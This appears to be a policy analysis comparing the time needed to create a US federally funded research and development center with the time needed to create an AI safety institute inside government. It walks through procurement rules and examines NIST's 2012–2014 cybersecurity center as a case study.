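# How long it takes to create a federally funded research and development center, compared with an AI institute inside government

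## What an FFRDC and an AI institute are, and when each counts as established

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a research organization that a US government agency funds and oversees, but a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term contract. Los Alamos National Laboratory and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory are FFRDCs. An AI safety institute is a newer kind of organization, a government unit that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom launched one in November 2023 and the United States announced one the same month, each inside an existing department.

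Either form could house a public program for evaluating AI. The two differ in how long they take to set up, and the size of that difference depends a good deal on which day counts as the start of each body.

### The center that an agency pays for and someone else runs

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, Gallo's (2026) overview for the Congressional Research Service, traces FFRDCs to the Second World War, when the government wanted scientists and engineers to work on radar and the atomic bomb. Many people believed then, and still do, that federal employment rules make such talent hard to recruit and keep. Many of those rules, including those on pay and hiring, don't apply to a contractor's employees. That exemption is probably the main attraction of an FFRDC for anyone hoping to hire machine-learning researchers.

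An FFRDC has a sponsor and an operator. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR, the rules for US federal purchasing), defines the sponsor as the agency that funds, manages and monitors the center and is responsible for its overall use. Several agencies can share a center if one of them acts as primary sponsor. The operator is the university, nonprofit or firm that runs the center, as a free-standing organization or a separate unit of a larger one. A written sponsoring agreement between the sponsor and operator sets the center's mission and terms for up to five years at a time, and the sponsor can renew it after a review.

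The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It released model texts in 2025 and began formal rulemaking in June 2026, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The rewrite makes little difference here because the regulation's *FAR Overhaul* text states the policy on FFRDCs in plainer words and keeps the same definition of a sponsor.

An FFRDC works more closely with its sponsor than an ordinary contractor does. It has access that other contractors lack, including to sensitive government data and the proprietary data of the government's suppliers, and it can use government staff, equipment and buildings. In return, it must act in the public interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that would give it a reason to bias its advice. A company that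 sold AI models, for example, could hardly operate a center that evaluated them. An FFRDC also may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies.

Under the definition, an FFRDC has access to "supplier data", but that wording doesn't require an AI company that sells nothing to the government to hand over a model. The 1967 memorandum that gave FFRDCs their name excluded organizations that mainly do "routine quality control and testing", and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the statistical arm of the National Science Foundation (NSF), still includes this criterion in its notes on FFRDCs. The exclusion would be a problem for a center that ran a fixed set of tests on every new model, but not for one that invented the tests.

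An FFRDC operator's freedom depends on how closely the sponsor supervises it as well as on the legal form. Gallo cites a 2013 report in which three think tanks from across the political spectrum complained that the Department of Energy had hundreds of site-office employees supervising its laboratories and approving decisions that research teams should have made. On this view, the sponsor can use oversight to take back much of the freedom it gave in the contract. The department's defenders can point to a long record of security and safety failures at Los Alamos, including a seven-month closure in 2004 that cost $370 million.

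As of February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 FFRDCs. The Department of Energy had 16 and the Department of Defense had 10. Of the 41, 26 were research laboratories, 10 were study and analysis centers, which advise on policy and strategy, and 5 were systems engineering centers, which help agencies specify, choose and test complex systems. The 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, 98.4 percent of it federal money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

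Those totals are a poor guide to the size of a new center, because spending varies enormously from one center to another. Sandia National Laboratories spent $4.7 billion in fiscal 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's center for nuclear waste analysis spent $4.4 million in federal funds the year before. The existing center most similar to an AI evaluation center is probably the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsors. It spent $23.6 million.

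An existing organization can also run a new center. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists 41 centers, 13 of them run by three organizations. The nonprofit MITRE runs six, RAND four and the Institute for Defense Analyses three. RAND has run one of its four since 1946. When such an organization wins the contract for a new center, it already has managers, offices and experience of working for a federal sponsor.

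### The institute inside a department

An in-government institute is a unit of a department, created by a minister or secretary and staffed mostly by public employees. It has no operator. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, described itself until this summer as a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the department advertised for a director, it offered £100,000 a year and membership of the civil service pension scheme. The US institute is part of NIST, which is in the Department of Commerce.

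A department can set up an AI institute quickly as a unit with no separate existence, because the department already has a budget, a payroll, lawyers and a building, and nobody has to hold a competition to choose who will run the unit. In the UK, creating an arm's-length body, a public organization that works at some distance from ministers, takes more steps. The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies* says that a department should set one up only as a last resort and has to write a business case for it. Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury must both give approval before anyone takes a decision, as the minister Anna Turley confirmed in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2026). An AI institute at arm's length would have had to meet all these requirements.

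Because it has no separate existence, the institute is also easy to move. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up its parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) covers the transfer in part of one sentence. By contrast, a sponsor that no longer wants an FFRDC must tell the other agencies that use the center, offer them the sponsorship, and phase the center out if none of them wants it.

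### Six dates in place of one

NSF adds a center to the official list of FFRDCs when the head of the sponsoring agency notifies it in writing that he or she has approved the center. For several recent centers, the list gives an exact day of creation. That date marks a legal status and doesn't show whether work had started. Sometimes nothing changes in practice. The Green Bank Observatory became a separate FFRDC on October 1, 2016, when it split from the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, but its spending appeared under the older observatory's name for four more fiscal years.

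Institutes have the opposite trouble. No register of them exists, so people tend to date them from a speech or a press release.

The question of how long either body took to create therefore has several defensible answers, some of them many months apart. Recording the same six milestones for every case makes the cases comparable.

| Milestone | FFRDC | In-government institute |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement or first notice | The agency publishes a notice of intent, saying that it means to sponsor a center and asking for comments | A minister or secretary announces the institute |
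| Leader or operator named | The agency awards the contract to an operator | The department names a director or chair |
| Money available | The sponsor puts funds on the contract | The department allots part of its budget, or the legislature votes new money |
| First staff at work | The operator's people start on a task for the sponsor | The first recruits or transferred officials start |
| First usable output | The center delivers a test, report or other product of its mission | The institute does the same |
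| Survival | The sponsor renews the agreement after a review | The institute outlasts a change of government |

The milestones can come in a different order. An institute that grows out of an earlier team, as the UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, can have staff at work before it is announced under its own name. An FFRDC's operator may already have a director in mind when it writes its bid.

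Funding is an imperfect sign that a center is established, because a center can have a signed contract and a willing customer and still be unable to start work. Congress sets an annual ceiling on staff-years, the amount of working time the Defense Department can buy from its centers. Officials told government auditors in 2018 that demand was well above the ceiling and that the centers had to postpone work to later years.

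Output is the most important milestone for anyone who wants AI systems tested, but it is also the one most open to loose interpretation. Here it means a test result or a report on the subject the body exists to study, and excludes launch speeches, job advertisements and strategy papers about the institute's own plans.

Survival takes years to observe, but leaving it out would make the faster form look better than it is. FFRDCs have a reputation for permanence, which many deserve. One Energy Department laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964, but other centers have disappeared. The Judiciary Modernization Engineering Center lost its FFRDC status in January 2021, and Green Bank went back into its parent observatory in October 2024. A center can also continue under a new operator, as Los Alamos did in 2006 and 2018.

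The UK institute has so far survived the loss of its department. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported a new director and a new chief strategy officer in August, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) followed in September. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus, but such damage would take longer to show than the two months this evidence covers.

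### Work before the announcement, and announcements before the work

Even with six dates, the comparison leaves out work done in private before the first date, which marks a public act. An agency that wants an FFRDC must determine that no existing source could do the job as well and that it has in-house experts who can judge the center's work. It can do much of this before it publishes anything. Officials also plan an institute before a minister announces it, and their work has no public date.

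The time before the first public announcement probably doesn't cancel out in the comparison, because the two announcements come at different points in the process. An agency publishes its notice of intent fairly early, before the comments, the bidding and the choice of operator. A minister usually speaks after the decision has been made. If an FFRDC and an institute each took 18 months from the first internal memo to the first usable test, but the agency published its notice in month 4 and the minister spoke in month 12, the public record would show 14 months for the FFRDC and 6 for the institute. The whole 8-month gap would come from the timing of the announcements.

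The numbers in that example are invented, but the British government does tend to announce new bodies late. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office updates guidance on quango creation ahead of Brexit* described guidance for arm's-length bodies under which the intention to create a new body became public at stage 11 of 12, and the first seven stages took place wholly inside the department. A unit within a department does not follow that procedure, so the period before its announcement may well be shorter. That period is also harder to reconstruct, because fewer rules require anyone to keep records.

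A launch date on its own is weak evidence that a government body can do its work yet. A British prime minister can create a new department over a weekend, but "it will not be running at full capacity for months, if not years," according to a 2019 Institute for Government report quoted in The Independent. One senior official who helped create the UK's business and energy department in 2016 told the Institute for Government that the department took around two years to operate properly as a single entity. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* put the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity. A department is far larger than an AI institute and usually has to merge staff from several places, so these figures are an upper limit on the delay and cost an institute might face.

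Both distortions make the institute's creation look faster than it was. The second is fairly easy to correct by counting to the first usable output instead of the launch. The first can be corrected only partly, by counting from an earlier date wherever a predecessor team or a published plan provides one. It also helps somewhat that NIST both sponsors the cybersecurity FFRDC and houses the US institute. The two bodies date from different administrations and deal with different subjects, but their shared parent agency removes at least one reason their timetables might differ.

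## The steps the procurement rules require, and the least time they allow

The procurement rules allow a civilian agency to go from its first public notice to a signed contract with an FFRDC operator in about 90 days. NIST took about a year and a half to do this for its cybersecurity center. The rules impose very few waiting periods, and most of the time is spent on work that has no deadline, especially choosing an operator.

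*35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, the FAR's section on new centers, lists ten things a sponsor must do, and holding a competition to choose the operator isn't one of them. The 2025 rewrite of the FAR keeps all ten and substantially changes only the public notice.

### Making the case for a center

An agency would normally start with the finding that no existing source could do the job as well as a new center. The FAR prescribes no method, length or form for this finding, so an agency could pay for a year-long market study or have two officials write a memo.

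The comparison has to cover the government's own staff as well as its contractors. Under the general policy in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a center is for long-term needs that "existing Government or contractor resources" can't meet as effectively. For an AI evaluation center at NIST, the Commerce Department would have to explain why neither its own AI institute nor the existing FFRDCs and private testing firms could do the testing.

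The government must also have in-house experts who can judge the center's work. Hiring more AI evaluators makes a center easier to supervise, but it also makes it harder to argue that the government needs one. Commerce could probably answer that a government team can be large enough to check testing methods but too small to run all the tests. No rule specifies how many experts are enough.

The sponsor must then define the center's purpose and mission clearly enough to separate its work from work that ordinary contractors should do. Everything the sponsor later gives the center must fit its purpose, mission, general scope or special competency, and to change the basic purpose, the sponsor must go through the same ten items again, including the notice. A mission limited to testing whether language models can help with biological weapons would be easy to defend against complaints from private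 firms, but it could be out of date within a few years. A mission as broad as "AI safety" would last longer but draw more complaints.

Four items govern how the center will run. The sponsor must set up controls that keep costs reasonable, keep its support for the center reasonably steady, have the center run by an autonomous organization or a separate unit of a larger one, and keep the center out of mass production unless legislation allows it. These items add little time because an agency can write most of them into draft contract documents while it works on other steps. Steady support is the hardest to promise because Congress funds most agencies one year at a time.

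The sponsor must also notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. A letter is enough, because the rule gives the office no veto and doesn't require the sponsor to wait for a reply. The head of the sponsoring agency, ordinarily the Secretary of Commerce for a center at NIST, must approve the center. The rules don't limit how long the approval can take or specify when it must come, but an agency would be unwise to invite bids for a center that its head might reject.

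### Three notices or one

The remaining item, the public notice, is the only one of the ten with a number of days attached. It comes in two versions.

Under the older text, FAR 5.205(b), the sponsor must publish at least three notices over a 90-day period before it establishes the center. The notices must appear both on the government's contracting website (the "governmentwide point of entry" in the FAR) and in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. The sponsor must use them to describe the scope and nature of the work and request comments.

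Section 35.404 of the rewritten rules requires the sponsor to publish at least one notice 90 days or more before it issues "the contract action". The notice must state the agency's intention and ask for comments, and it needs to appear only on the contracting website. The notice rule has moved from section 5.205 to Part 35, which contains the other FFRDC rules. Schwabe's *Part 5* (2025), a law firm's copy of the rewritten rules on publicizing contracts, no longer has a section 5.205 in its contents list.

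The rewritten rule reduces paperwork but saves hardly any time. Under the old rule, an agency could publish notices on days 0, 45 and 90 and establish its center right after the last one. Under the new rule, it publishes a notice on day 0 and waits until day 90. The main practical benefit is having fewer notices to get wrong. An agency that forgot the second of the three notices under the old rule could have to publish again and wait longer.

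The new text is unclear about whether the 90 days must end before the contract is awarded or before the competition begins. It refers to "issuing the contract action", and the rewritten Part 5 defines a "contract action" as an action that results in a contract, which most naturally means the award. But that definition applies only to Part 5, and in ordinary procurement language agencies issue solicitations and award contracts. Someone could therefore read the phrase as issuing the request for proposals, the document that invites organizations to bid, which would make the whole procedure take longer. The award seems the better reading, partly because it matches the older rule, under which the notices had to come before the sponsor established the center. A cautious contracting officer might still wait until the 90 days end to request proposals, because comments on whether to have a center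 are most useful before anyone has started writing a bid for it.

In both versions, the sponsor can skip the notice if a law requires it to create the center, as the Homeland Security Act of 2002 did for one center. A statute that only permits an agency to create a center probably wouldn't qualify.

### The text that binds the Commerce Department

The rewritten FAR is still a model text and has no force at the Commerce Department by itself, according to a footnote in *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Deviation Procedures for Agency Implementation* (Bradley, 2026). It takes effect there only when Olivia Bradley, the department's senior procurement executive, signs a deviation, which is formal permission to depart from the regulation.

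The Department of Commerce's *Class Deviation from the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), signed on December 19, 2025, covers the whole FAR (Parts 1 through 53) and stays in force until the department rescinds it or it is incorporated into the FAR. In the accompanying memorandum, the Department of Commerce (2025) replaced 14 earlier memoranda with this deviation and postponed the December 15 effective dates to January 15, 2026. The department lists a revised version, dated July 16, 2026, with the same coverage. The one-notice rule therefore almost certainly governs any new center at NIST today.

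The Department of Commerce also has its own supplement to the FAR. The department's *Class Deviation from the Commerce Acquisition Regulation* (2026) changed ten parts of that supplement in April, but not the part on research contracting, so anything the supplement adds on research contracts still applies.

The formal rulemaking hasn't finished. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), described the June 2026 proposals as the first of three releases. The second, on September 18, included Part 35 and set an October 19 deadline for comments. By then the government had proposed eight of the 12 rules that together will replace the FAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), and had given no date for the final rules. On November 9, OMB official Eric Ueland called the rewrite "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's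 *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

Until a final rule takes effect, the three-notice version remains the official regulation, but agencies that adopted the model text use the one-notice version. Wiley says virtually all agencies have adopted it. The one-notice version will probably survive. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) summarizes the September proposal for Part 35 as changes to how agencies solicit and judge research bids, and does not mention the FFRDC notice.

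### What the sponsor and operator must agree

Under *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, the sponsoring agreement must be ready when the center is established. The two sides can put it in the contract, in another legal instrument or in a separate document, as long as the sponsor labels it clearly. Either the agreement or the sponsor's own policies must cover at least these points:

- the center's purpose and mission
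- how the two sides would end the relationship in an orderly way, settle debts and divide assets, including who owns the capital equipment
- how they will identify any earnings the center keeps, and what it may do with them
- a ban on the center competing with ordinary organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC
- whether the center may work for anyone besides its sponsor and, if so, for whom and by what procedure

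They can add other terms, such as which costs need approval in advance and how to negotiate a fee.

The clause on assets would need careful drafting for an AI center, because computing hardware is expensive and loses value quickly. It would have to specify, for example, who owns a cluster of AI chips if the operator buys it with federal money and loses the contract three years later.

The clause on outside work may matter more. An AI company might want to pay the center to test a model before release. The older text includes profit-making organizations among its examples of possible outside customers. The shorter list in the rewritten text has only other federal agencies, state and local governments, and nonprofits. These are examples, so the change doesn't forbid a center from taking a company's money, but a sponsor that wanted to allow it would have less support in the text. The center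 would also have to avoid conflicts of interest, which is difficult when the companies it tests are also its customers.

None of this has to add time. An agency can draft the agreement during the notice period and attach it to the request for proposals, so that bidders know the terms before they bid. If the agency drafts it after choosing an operator, the winner has more bargaining power, because the agency can't turn to anyone else without reopening the competition.

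### Choosing the operator

The general competition rules for federal contracts also apply to FFRDC contracts. A full competition usually has four stages: a draft request for proposals, a final request, evaluation, and negotiation.

The draft request is optional. For complex work, contracting officers "should" let possible bidders comment on the requirements, for example at a meeting before bids are due. An agency in a hurry can skip the draft, but it may then discover an error in the final request only after bidders have spent weeks on their proposals.

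Minimum response times apply once the agency moves to the real competition. Federal statute normally requires an agency to announce a solicitation at least 15 days before issuing it, and to give organizations at least 45 days from that announcement to submit research and development proposals. The long-standing FAR text also gives bidders at least 30 days from the solicitation itself on contracts of this size, so the 15-day and 30-day minimums add up to the same 45 days. The rewrite of the FAR can't shorten the periods set by statute. In June the government proposed a change of layout that would put the minimum posting times in a table that is easier to read, according to FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process*.

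The rules set no deadline for evaluating proposals. Under the rewritten Part 35, contracting officers are to consider each bidder's understanding of the work, proposed methods, access to scientists and facilities, experience, and management. Cost matters but doesn't usually decide who wins a research contract. Panels of experts have to read long proposals and defend their scores in writing. For an AI center, the panelists would need to understand AI evaluation and have no ties to any bidder. People with that expertise are scarce, and many of them work for AI companies or for organizations that would bid.

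Negotiation has no deadline either. The government's September proposal would let a contracting officer negotiate more than once with one bidder without doing the same for the others, according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). That could save weeks when a strong proposal has a fixable problem, but it could also give a losing bidder a new reason to complain.

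According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the September package would also drop language that favored a limited pool of "well-established" organizations. That would make it a little easier for a young AI research group to compete with MITRE or RAND. But contracting officers would have to treat fixed-price contracts as the default and go through new justification and approval steps to use any other kind. This would probably add a step for an AI center that wanted a cost-reimbursement contract, in which the government pays actual costs. Research centers often use these contracts because several years of research is hard to price in advance.

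Under federal law, an agency can skip full competition for a contract that establishes or maintains an essential research capability at a nonprofit, a university or an FFRDC. The agency must justify its choice in writing, and other organizations can challenge it. The agency avoids bidding and evaluation but must still give the 90-day notice.

### When a losing bidder protests

A losing bidder can file a bid protest with the agency, the Court of Federal Claims, or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A GAO protest matters most for the timetable because it can stop the contract automatically.

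The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 created this automatic stay. If GAO notifies the agency of a protest within 10 days of the award, or within 5 days of the date the agency offers for a required debriefing, whichever is later, the operator generally can't start work until GAO decides. A debriefing is a meeting or letter in which the agency explains why a bidder lost. GAO has 100 days from the filing to decide, or 65 under a faster procedure. The agency can override the stay if it finds in writing that the government's best interests, or urgent and compelling circumstances, require work to go ahead. The court has no automatic stay and no fixed deadline, although a judge can order a halt.

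If GAO upholds the protest, it usually recommends that the agency correct the mistake, which can mean evaluating the bids again. Nothing limits how long that takes, and a bidder can protest the new decision.

Reports differ on whether the rewrite will change this. FedScoop reported that the June proposals would move the protest system from GAO to the agencies. National Law Review's *FAR Council Launches “Revolutionary” Overhaul* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Womble Bond Dickinson, found the core framework "largely intact", with changes that might encourage more companies to protest to the agency first. The lawyers' reading is much more likely to be right, because a regulation can't repeal the statute that gives GAO its powers. Also, the passage FedScoop quotes from the rule is about increasing confidence in agency protests, which could be done without changing GAO's role.

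### Extra steps for Defense Department money

Some centers face a further wait under a federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 4126. According to *35.017-7 Limitation on the creation of new FFRDC's*, the statute applies to the secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Homeland Security and to the administrator of NASA. None of them may use Defense Department appropriations to operate an FFRDC that didn't exist before June 2, 1986, until 60 days after Congress receives a report from the head of the agency on the center's purpose, mission and general scope.

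Congress doesn't have to approve the report. The 60 days give members time to object, or to block the money through other legislation.

The Secretary of Commerce isn't on the list, so a Commerce center that runs on Commerce's own budget needs no such report. A report might be needed if the Defense Department wanted to help pay for an AI evaluation center at NIST, because the Secretary of Defense is on the list. Even then, the wait would add no time if Congress received the report by day 30 of the notice period, because both periods would be over by day 90.

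### The legal minimum in days

The table shows the fastest timetable a civilian agency could lawfully follow for a competed contract, counted from its first public notice (day 0). It assumes that the agency finished its study of the need, its mission statement and its draft contract documents before day 0, that the notice period runs until the award, and that nobody files a protest.

| Day | What the agency does | What limits the date |
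|---|---|---|
| 0 | Publishes the notice of intent, announces the coming solicitation and writes to the White House science office | Nothing; the agency picks the day |
| 15 | Issues the request for proposals | 15 days from the announcement |
| 45 | Receives the proposals | 45 days from the announcement and 30 from the request |
| 45 to 90 | Reads the comments, evaluates the proposals, negotiates, completes the sponsoring agreement and gets the agency head's approval | No deadline for any of these |
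| 90 | Awards the contract | 90 days from the notice of intent |

The required procurement steps take at least 90 days, a minimum set by the notice of intent alone. Bidding and nearly all the other steps take place within the notice period. The older three-notice rule gives practically the same minimum.

No agency is likely to meet this timetable. The agency would have 45 days to evaluate and negotiate a contract for an entire research organization. It would also have to invite bids two weeks after asking the public whether the center is a good idea, which would make the request for comments look like a formality.

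If the 90 days must run before the agency issues the request for proposals, the minimum rises to about 120 days plus the time for evaluation and negotiation. The agency would announce the request on day 75, issue it on day 90 and receive proposals on day 120. With the same 45 days for evaluation and negotiation, the award would come on day 165.

A protest adds more time than any of the official waiting periods. Suppose the agency awards the contract on day 90 and a losing bidder files at GAO 10 days later, just in time to trigger the stay. GAO could take until day 200 to decide, and the operator would then start about 110 days late even if the agency won. Under the slower reading, the same protest would push the start to about day 275.

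Even that is only about half of the 18 months that NIST needed. Most of the rest must have gone to steps without a deadline, such as evaluation and negotiation, which can't begin until the proposals arrive. The legal minimum also ends at the award, so it excludes the time the operator needs to hire people and produce a first test.

Congress could shorten the minimum further by passing a law that requires Commerce to create the center. The agency would then not have to give the 90-day notice. It could receive proposals 45 days after announcing the solicitation and award the contract as soon as it had evaluated them. If the law also named the operator, no bidding period would be needed. But the agency would have to wait for the law to pass, which could easily take longer than the 90 days saved by skipping the notice.

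## NIST's cybersecurity center, 2012 to 2014

NIST took 515 days, just under 17 months, to go from its first public notice about a cybersecurity FFRDC to a contract with an operator. The mandatory notice period accounted for only 90 of those days. Almost half of the total, 254 days, passed between the end of the comment period and the final request for proposals, while NIST worked out the terms of the competition. Evaluation and negotiation took less than four months.

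NIST had also opened its own cybersecurity center in 2012, which kept working while NIST waited for the FFRDC. The case therefore includes both a center inside government and an FFRDC at the same agency.

### The in-house center

On February 21, 2012, NIST announced the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a joint project with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County. NIST researchers would work there with the makers and users of security products on practical problems, such as protecting medical records or cloud services. Congress had already given NIST $10 million in fiscal 2012 to establish the partnership.

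The center started in temporary space on a campus that nine Maryland universities share (Kinling, 2016, *NIST and NCCoE Celebrate Move to Expanded Cybersecurity Facility*). In April 2013, 14 months after the launch, NIST signed formal partnerships with 11 major companies. It announced its plan for an FFRDC a week later.

Federal employees manage the Center of Excellence. A contractor runs the FFRDC that supports it, now called the National Cybersecurity FFRDC. The two are easy to confuse, partly because federal spending statistics list the FFRDC under the center's name.

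### Three notices in three months

NIST published its first notice of intent on April 22, 2013. In the accompanying announcement, NIST director Patrick Gallagher called an FFRDC the most effective way for the center to work with private companies. Federal staff would still manage the center overall, while the FFRDC's operator would supply research and engineering, manage projects and run the building.

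The older rule applied, so NIST had to publish three notices over 90 days. It published the second on June 21 and the third on July 16, and took comments until July 22. That was 91 days after the first notice, about as soon as the rule allowed NIST to finish this step.

The rest of the schedule slipped. NIST expected to post the request for proposals in summer 2013, according to its first notice, *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2013), though its press announcement on the same day gave the fall. The third notice, published in mid-July, still gave the summer, but NIST didn't post the final request until April 2014.

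Lack of political support probably wasn't the reason. Senator Barbara Mikulski of Maryland backed the center from its launch and endorsed the FFRDC plan in April 2013. By the time of the award, she chaired the Senate committee that funds NIST.

### Objections to the new center

Most of the 46 commenters asked how the competition would work. NIST received 73 comments and questions about the procurement and related topics, three comments opposing the center, and two opposing government spending in general. It answered the opponents on January 10, 2014, in a fourth notice, *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center*.

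One commenter objected that NIST hadn't shown existing FFRDCs and contracts to be inadequate. NIST replied that it had reviewed the 40 FFRDCs and found only one with cybersecurity in its mission and vision statement, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. NIST judged that institute's mission and staff too narrow for a center meant to help businesses adopt commercial security products.

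A review of mission statements is weak evidence of what the existing operators could do. MITRE, which won the contract, already ran six other FFRDCs and claimed more than four decades of cybersecurity work, so the skills were clearly available within the FFRDC system. NIST had a better case for a new center on mission than on skills, because an FFRDC can accept only work that fits its purpose, however able its staff are.

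NIST also changed the wording of its finding. In the 2013 notices, NIST determined that no existing FFRDC or "contract vehicles" offered the services it required. A contract vehicle is an existing agreement through which an agency can order work, so an agency can lack one even when many suitable firms are available to hire. By January 2014, NIST had determined that no existing alternative sources could effectively meet its needs, which is much closer to the test in the FAR.

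Two commenters pointed out that hundreds of private firms could do the work. This was easy to argue because the tasks listed in the notices included computer support, custodial work and control of building access. NIST accepted that private firms had the technical ability, but doubted that companies seeking profit and future business would be as objective as an FFRDC operator.

The commenters answered that companies could deal with conflicts of interest by selling off parts of their business or by accepting the protections already in ordinary contracts. NIST replied that an FFRDC operator would have no motive of profit or competitive advantage, and that the operator might see the intellectual property of many companies, some of them competitors.

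The argument about motives is fairly weak, because an FFRDC's operator need not be a nonprofit. The Federal Acquisition Regulation allows an industrial firm to operate one, as NIST noted when it invited bids. The protection comes mainly from the conflict-of-interest rules.

The argument about intellectual property is stronger. A company that sold security software would have a conflict of interest in handling its rivals' confidential designs, and the rivals might refuse to take part. An AI evaluation center would face the same problem if it tested unreleased models from several developers.

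Two commenters complained that NIST hadn't clearly stated the center's basis, purpose and mission. NIST promised more detail in the draft request for proposals. A third commenter warned of uncontrolled costs and criticism from Congress. NIST acknowledged that the planned contract would let it order new tasks for years without further competition. It promised to review the scope before inviting bids and to negotiate the cost of every task before work began.

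### From the draft request to the award

On December 26, 2013, NIST announced a partial draft of the request for proposals. This came 157 days after comments closed, the longest interval in the sequence. A 16-day government shutdown in October accounts for about a tenth of that time. NIST also had to answer dozens of questions and design a 25-year contract.

About 13 days later, on January 8, NIST held an industry day, a meeting where potential bidders could hear the plans and ask questions. Three of the five presenters came from the in-house center, including its acting director and deputy director. NIST published official answers to the participants' questions on February 4 (NIST, 2014) and answers to written comments on the draft on February 19.

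The next day, NIST's *Presolicitation Notice* (2014) described the need for the FFRDC as an "urgent national requirement". NIST expected to issue the final request in about 16 days but took 41, by which time almost a year had passed since the first notice.

NIST issued the final request on April 2, 2014. It let bidders visit the center's existing and future buildings on May 9 and moved the deadline for bids from May 22 to May 29. NIST received three bids, according to HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010*, a commercial compilation of federal contract data. It awarded the contract to MITRE on September 19 and announced it on September 24.

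The table divides the 515 days into the stages NIST went through and lists the legal minimums that apply within each one.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices and public comments | April 22 to July 22, 2013 | 91 | 18% | 90 days |
| Preparing the partial draft | July 22 to December 26, 2013 | 157 | 30% | None |
| Consulting bidders and finishing the request | December 26, 2013 to April 2, 2014 | 97 | 19% | 15 days from announcing the request to issuing it |
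| Bidding | April 2 to May 29, 2014 | 57 | 11% | 30 days |
| Evaluation, negotiation and award | May 29 to September 19, 2014 | 113 | 22% | None |

NIST could have saved the most time by writing the request before or during the notice period. If it had issued the final request on July 22, 2013, and spent as long on bidding and evaluation as it actually did, it would have awarded the contract in early January 2014, less than nine months after the first notice. But the public comments would have had almost no chance to influence the request, and two commenters had complained that NIST hadn't made its plans clear.

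The draft and the industry day were optional, and they added the 97 days between the draft and the final request. NIST expected these steps to make the later stages more efficient, and they may have done so. NIST then took sixteen weeks to judge three bids and settle terms with the winner, which is fairly short for a contract that could last 25 years.

A protest doesn't appear to have delayed the operator. The contract data give September 29 as the start date, 10 days after the award.

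### A $5 billion ceiling and $29 million of work

MITRE won an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which sets general terms and a maximum value and lets the agency order specific tasks as it needs them. The first period is five years, and four five-year options could extend the contract to 2039.

The maximum value grew during the procurement. In the December 2013 draft it was $400 million for the first five years. In February 2014 it was $2 billion for the full 25 years, the same amount per year. Six weeks later, the final request raised it to $5 billion. The increase gives some support to the commenter who had worried about cost, because it more than doubled the work NIST could order without another competition.

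NIST's first orders were much smaller. In the award notice, NIST (2014) listed three tasks with a combined ceiling of about $29.2 million:

- $6.1 million over two years to develop "use cases", which are tested solutions to a particular industry's security problems
- $5.5 million over two years for "building blocks", which address technical problems that several industries share
- $17.6 million over five years for managing the FFRDC's operations and planning its facilities

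Operations and planning thus accounted for 60 percent of the initial money. If the funding for each of the three tasks is spread evenly over its term, they come to about $9 million a year at the start. That is a plausible budget for the 40 information security professionals MITRE expected to employ (University System of Maryland, *NIST Cyber Security FFRDC Initiative Briefing*, 2014). The university system partnered with MITRE through its College Park and Baltimore County campuses.

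The $5 billion contract ceiling is a poor guide to the center's size. According to HigherGov, NIST had committed about $233 million by March 2025, more than 10 years into the contract. That is about 5 percent of the ceiling, or roughly $22 million a year. An estimate for a similar AI center based on the ceiling would be $200 million a year, about nine times the actual rate.

### The first staff and the first guide

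The date work started is less clear than the date of the award. MITRE's staff could begin under the contract on September 29, 2014, and the in-house center in Rockville, Maryland, already had a laboratory for them. Some probably started that fall, since two of the first tasks were to last only two years. On October 3, however, MITRE was still forecasting its staff of 40.

NIST had a usable product by February 8, 2016, when it opened a permanent building for the Center of Excellence. At the ceremony, the head of the New York Power Authority announced that the authority would be the first utility to adopt a new NIST guide on controlling access to a utility's networks and facilities. That was almost 17 months after the award, and two years and nine months after the first notice of intent.

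Neither figure measures the FFRDC's speed well. NIST published the guide as a draft in August 2015, about 11 months after the award, and didn't issue the final version until July 2018. MITRE's staff may also have delivered other work sooner. The in-house center was working with the energy industry before MITRE arrived, as NIST noted when it announced the award, so federal employees may deserve part of the credit for the guide. If a published draft counts as an output, the combined center probably produced its first by August 2015.

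### Renewal to 2029

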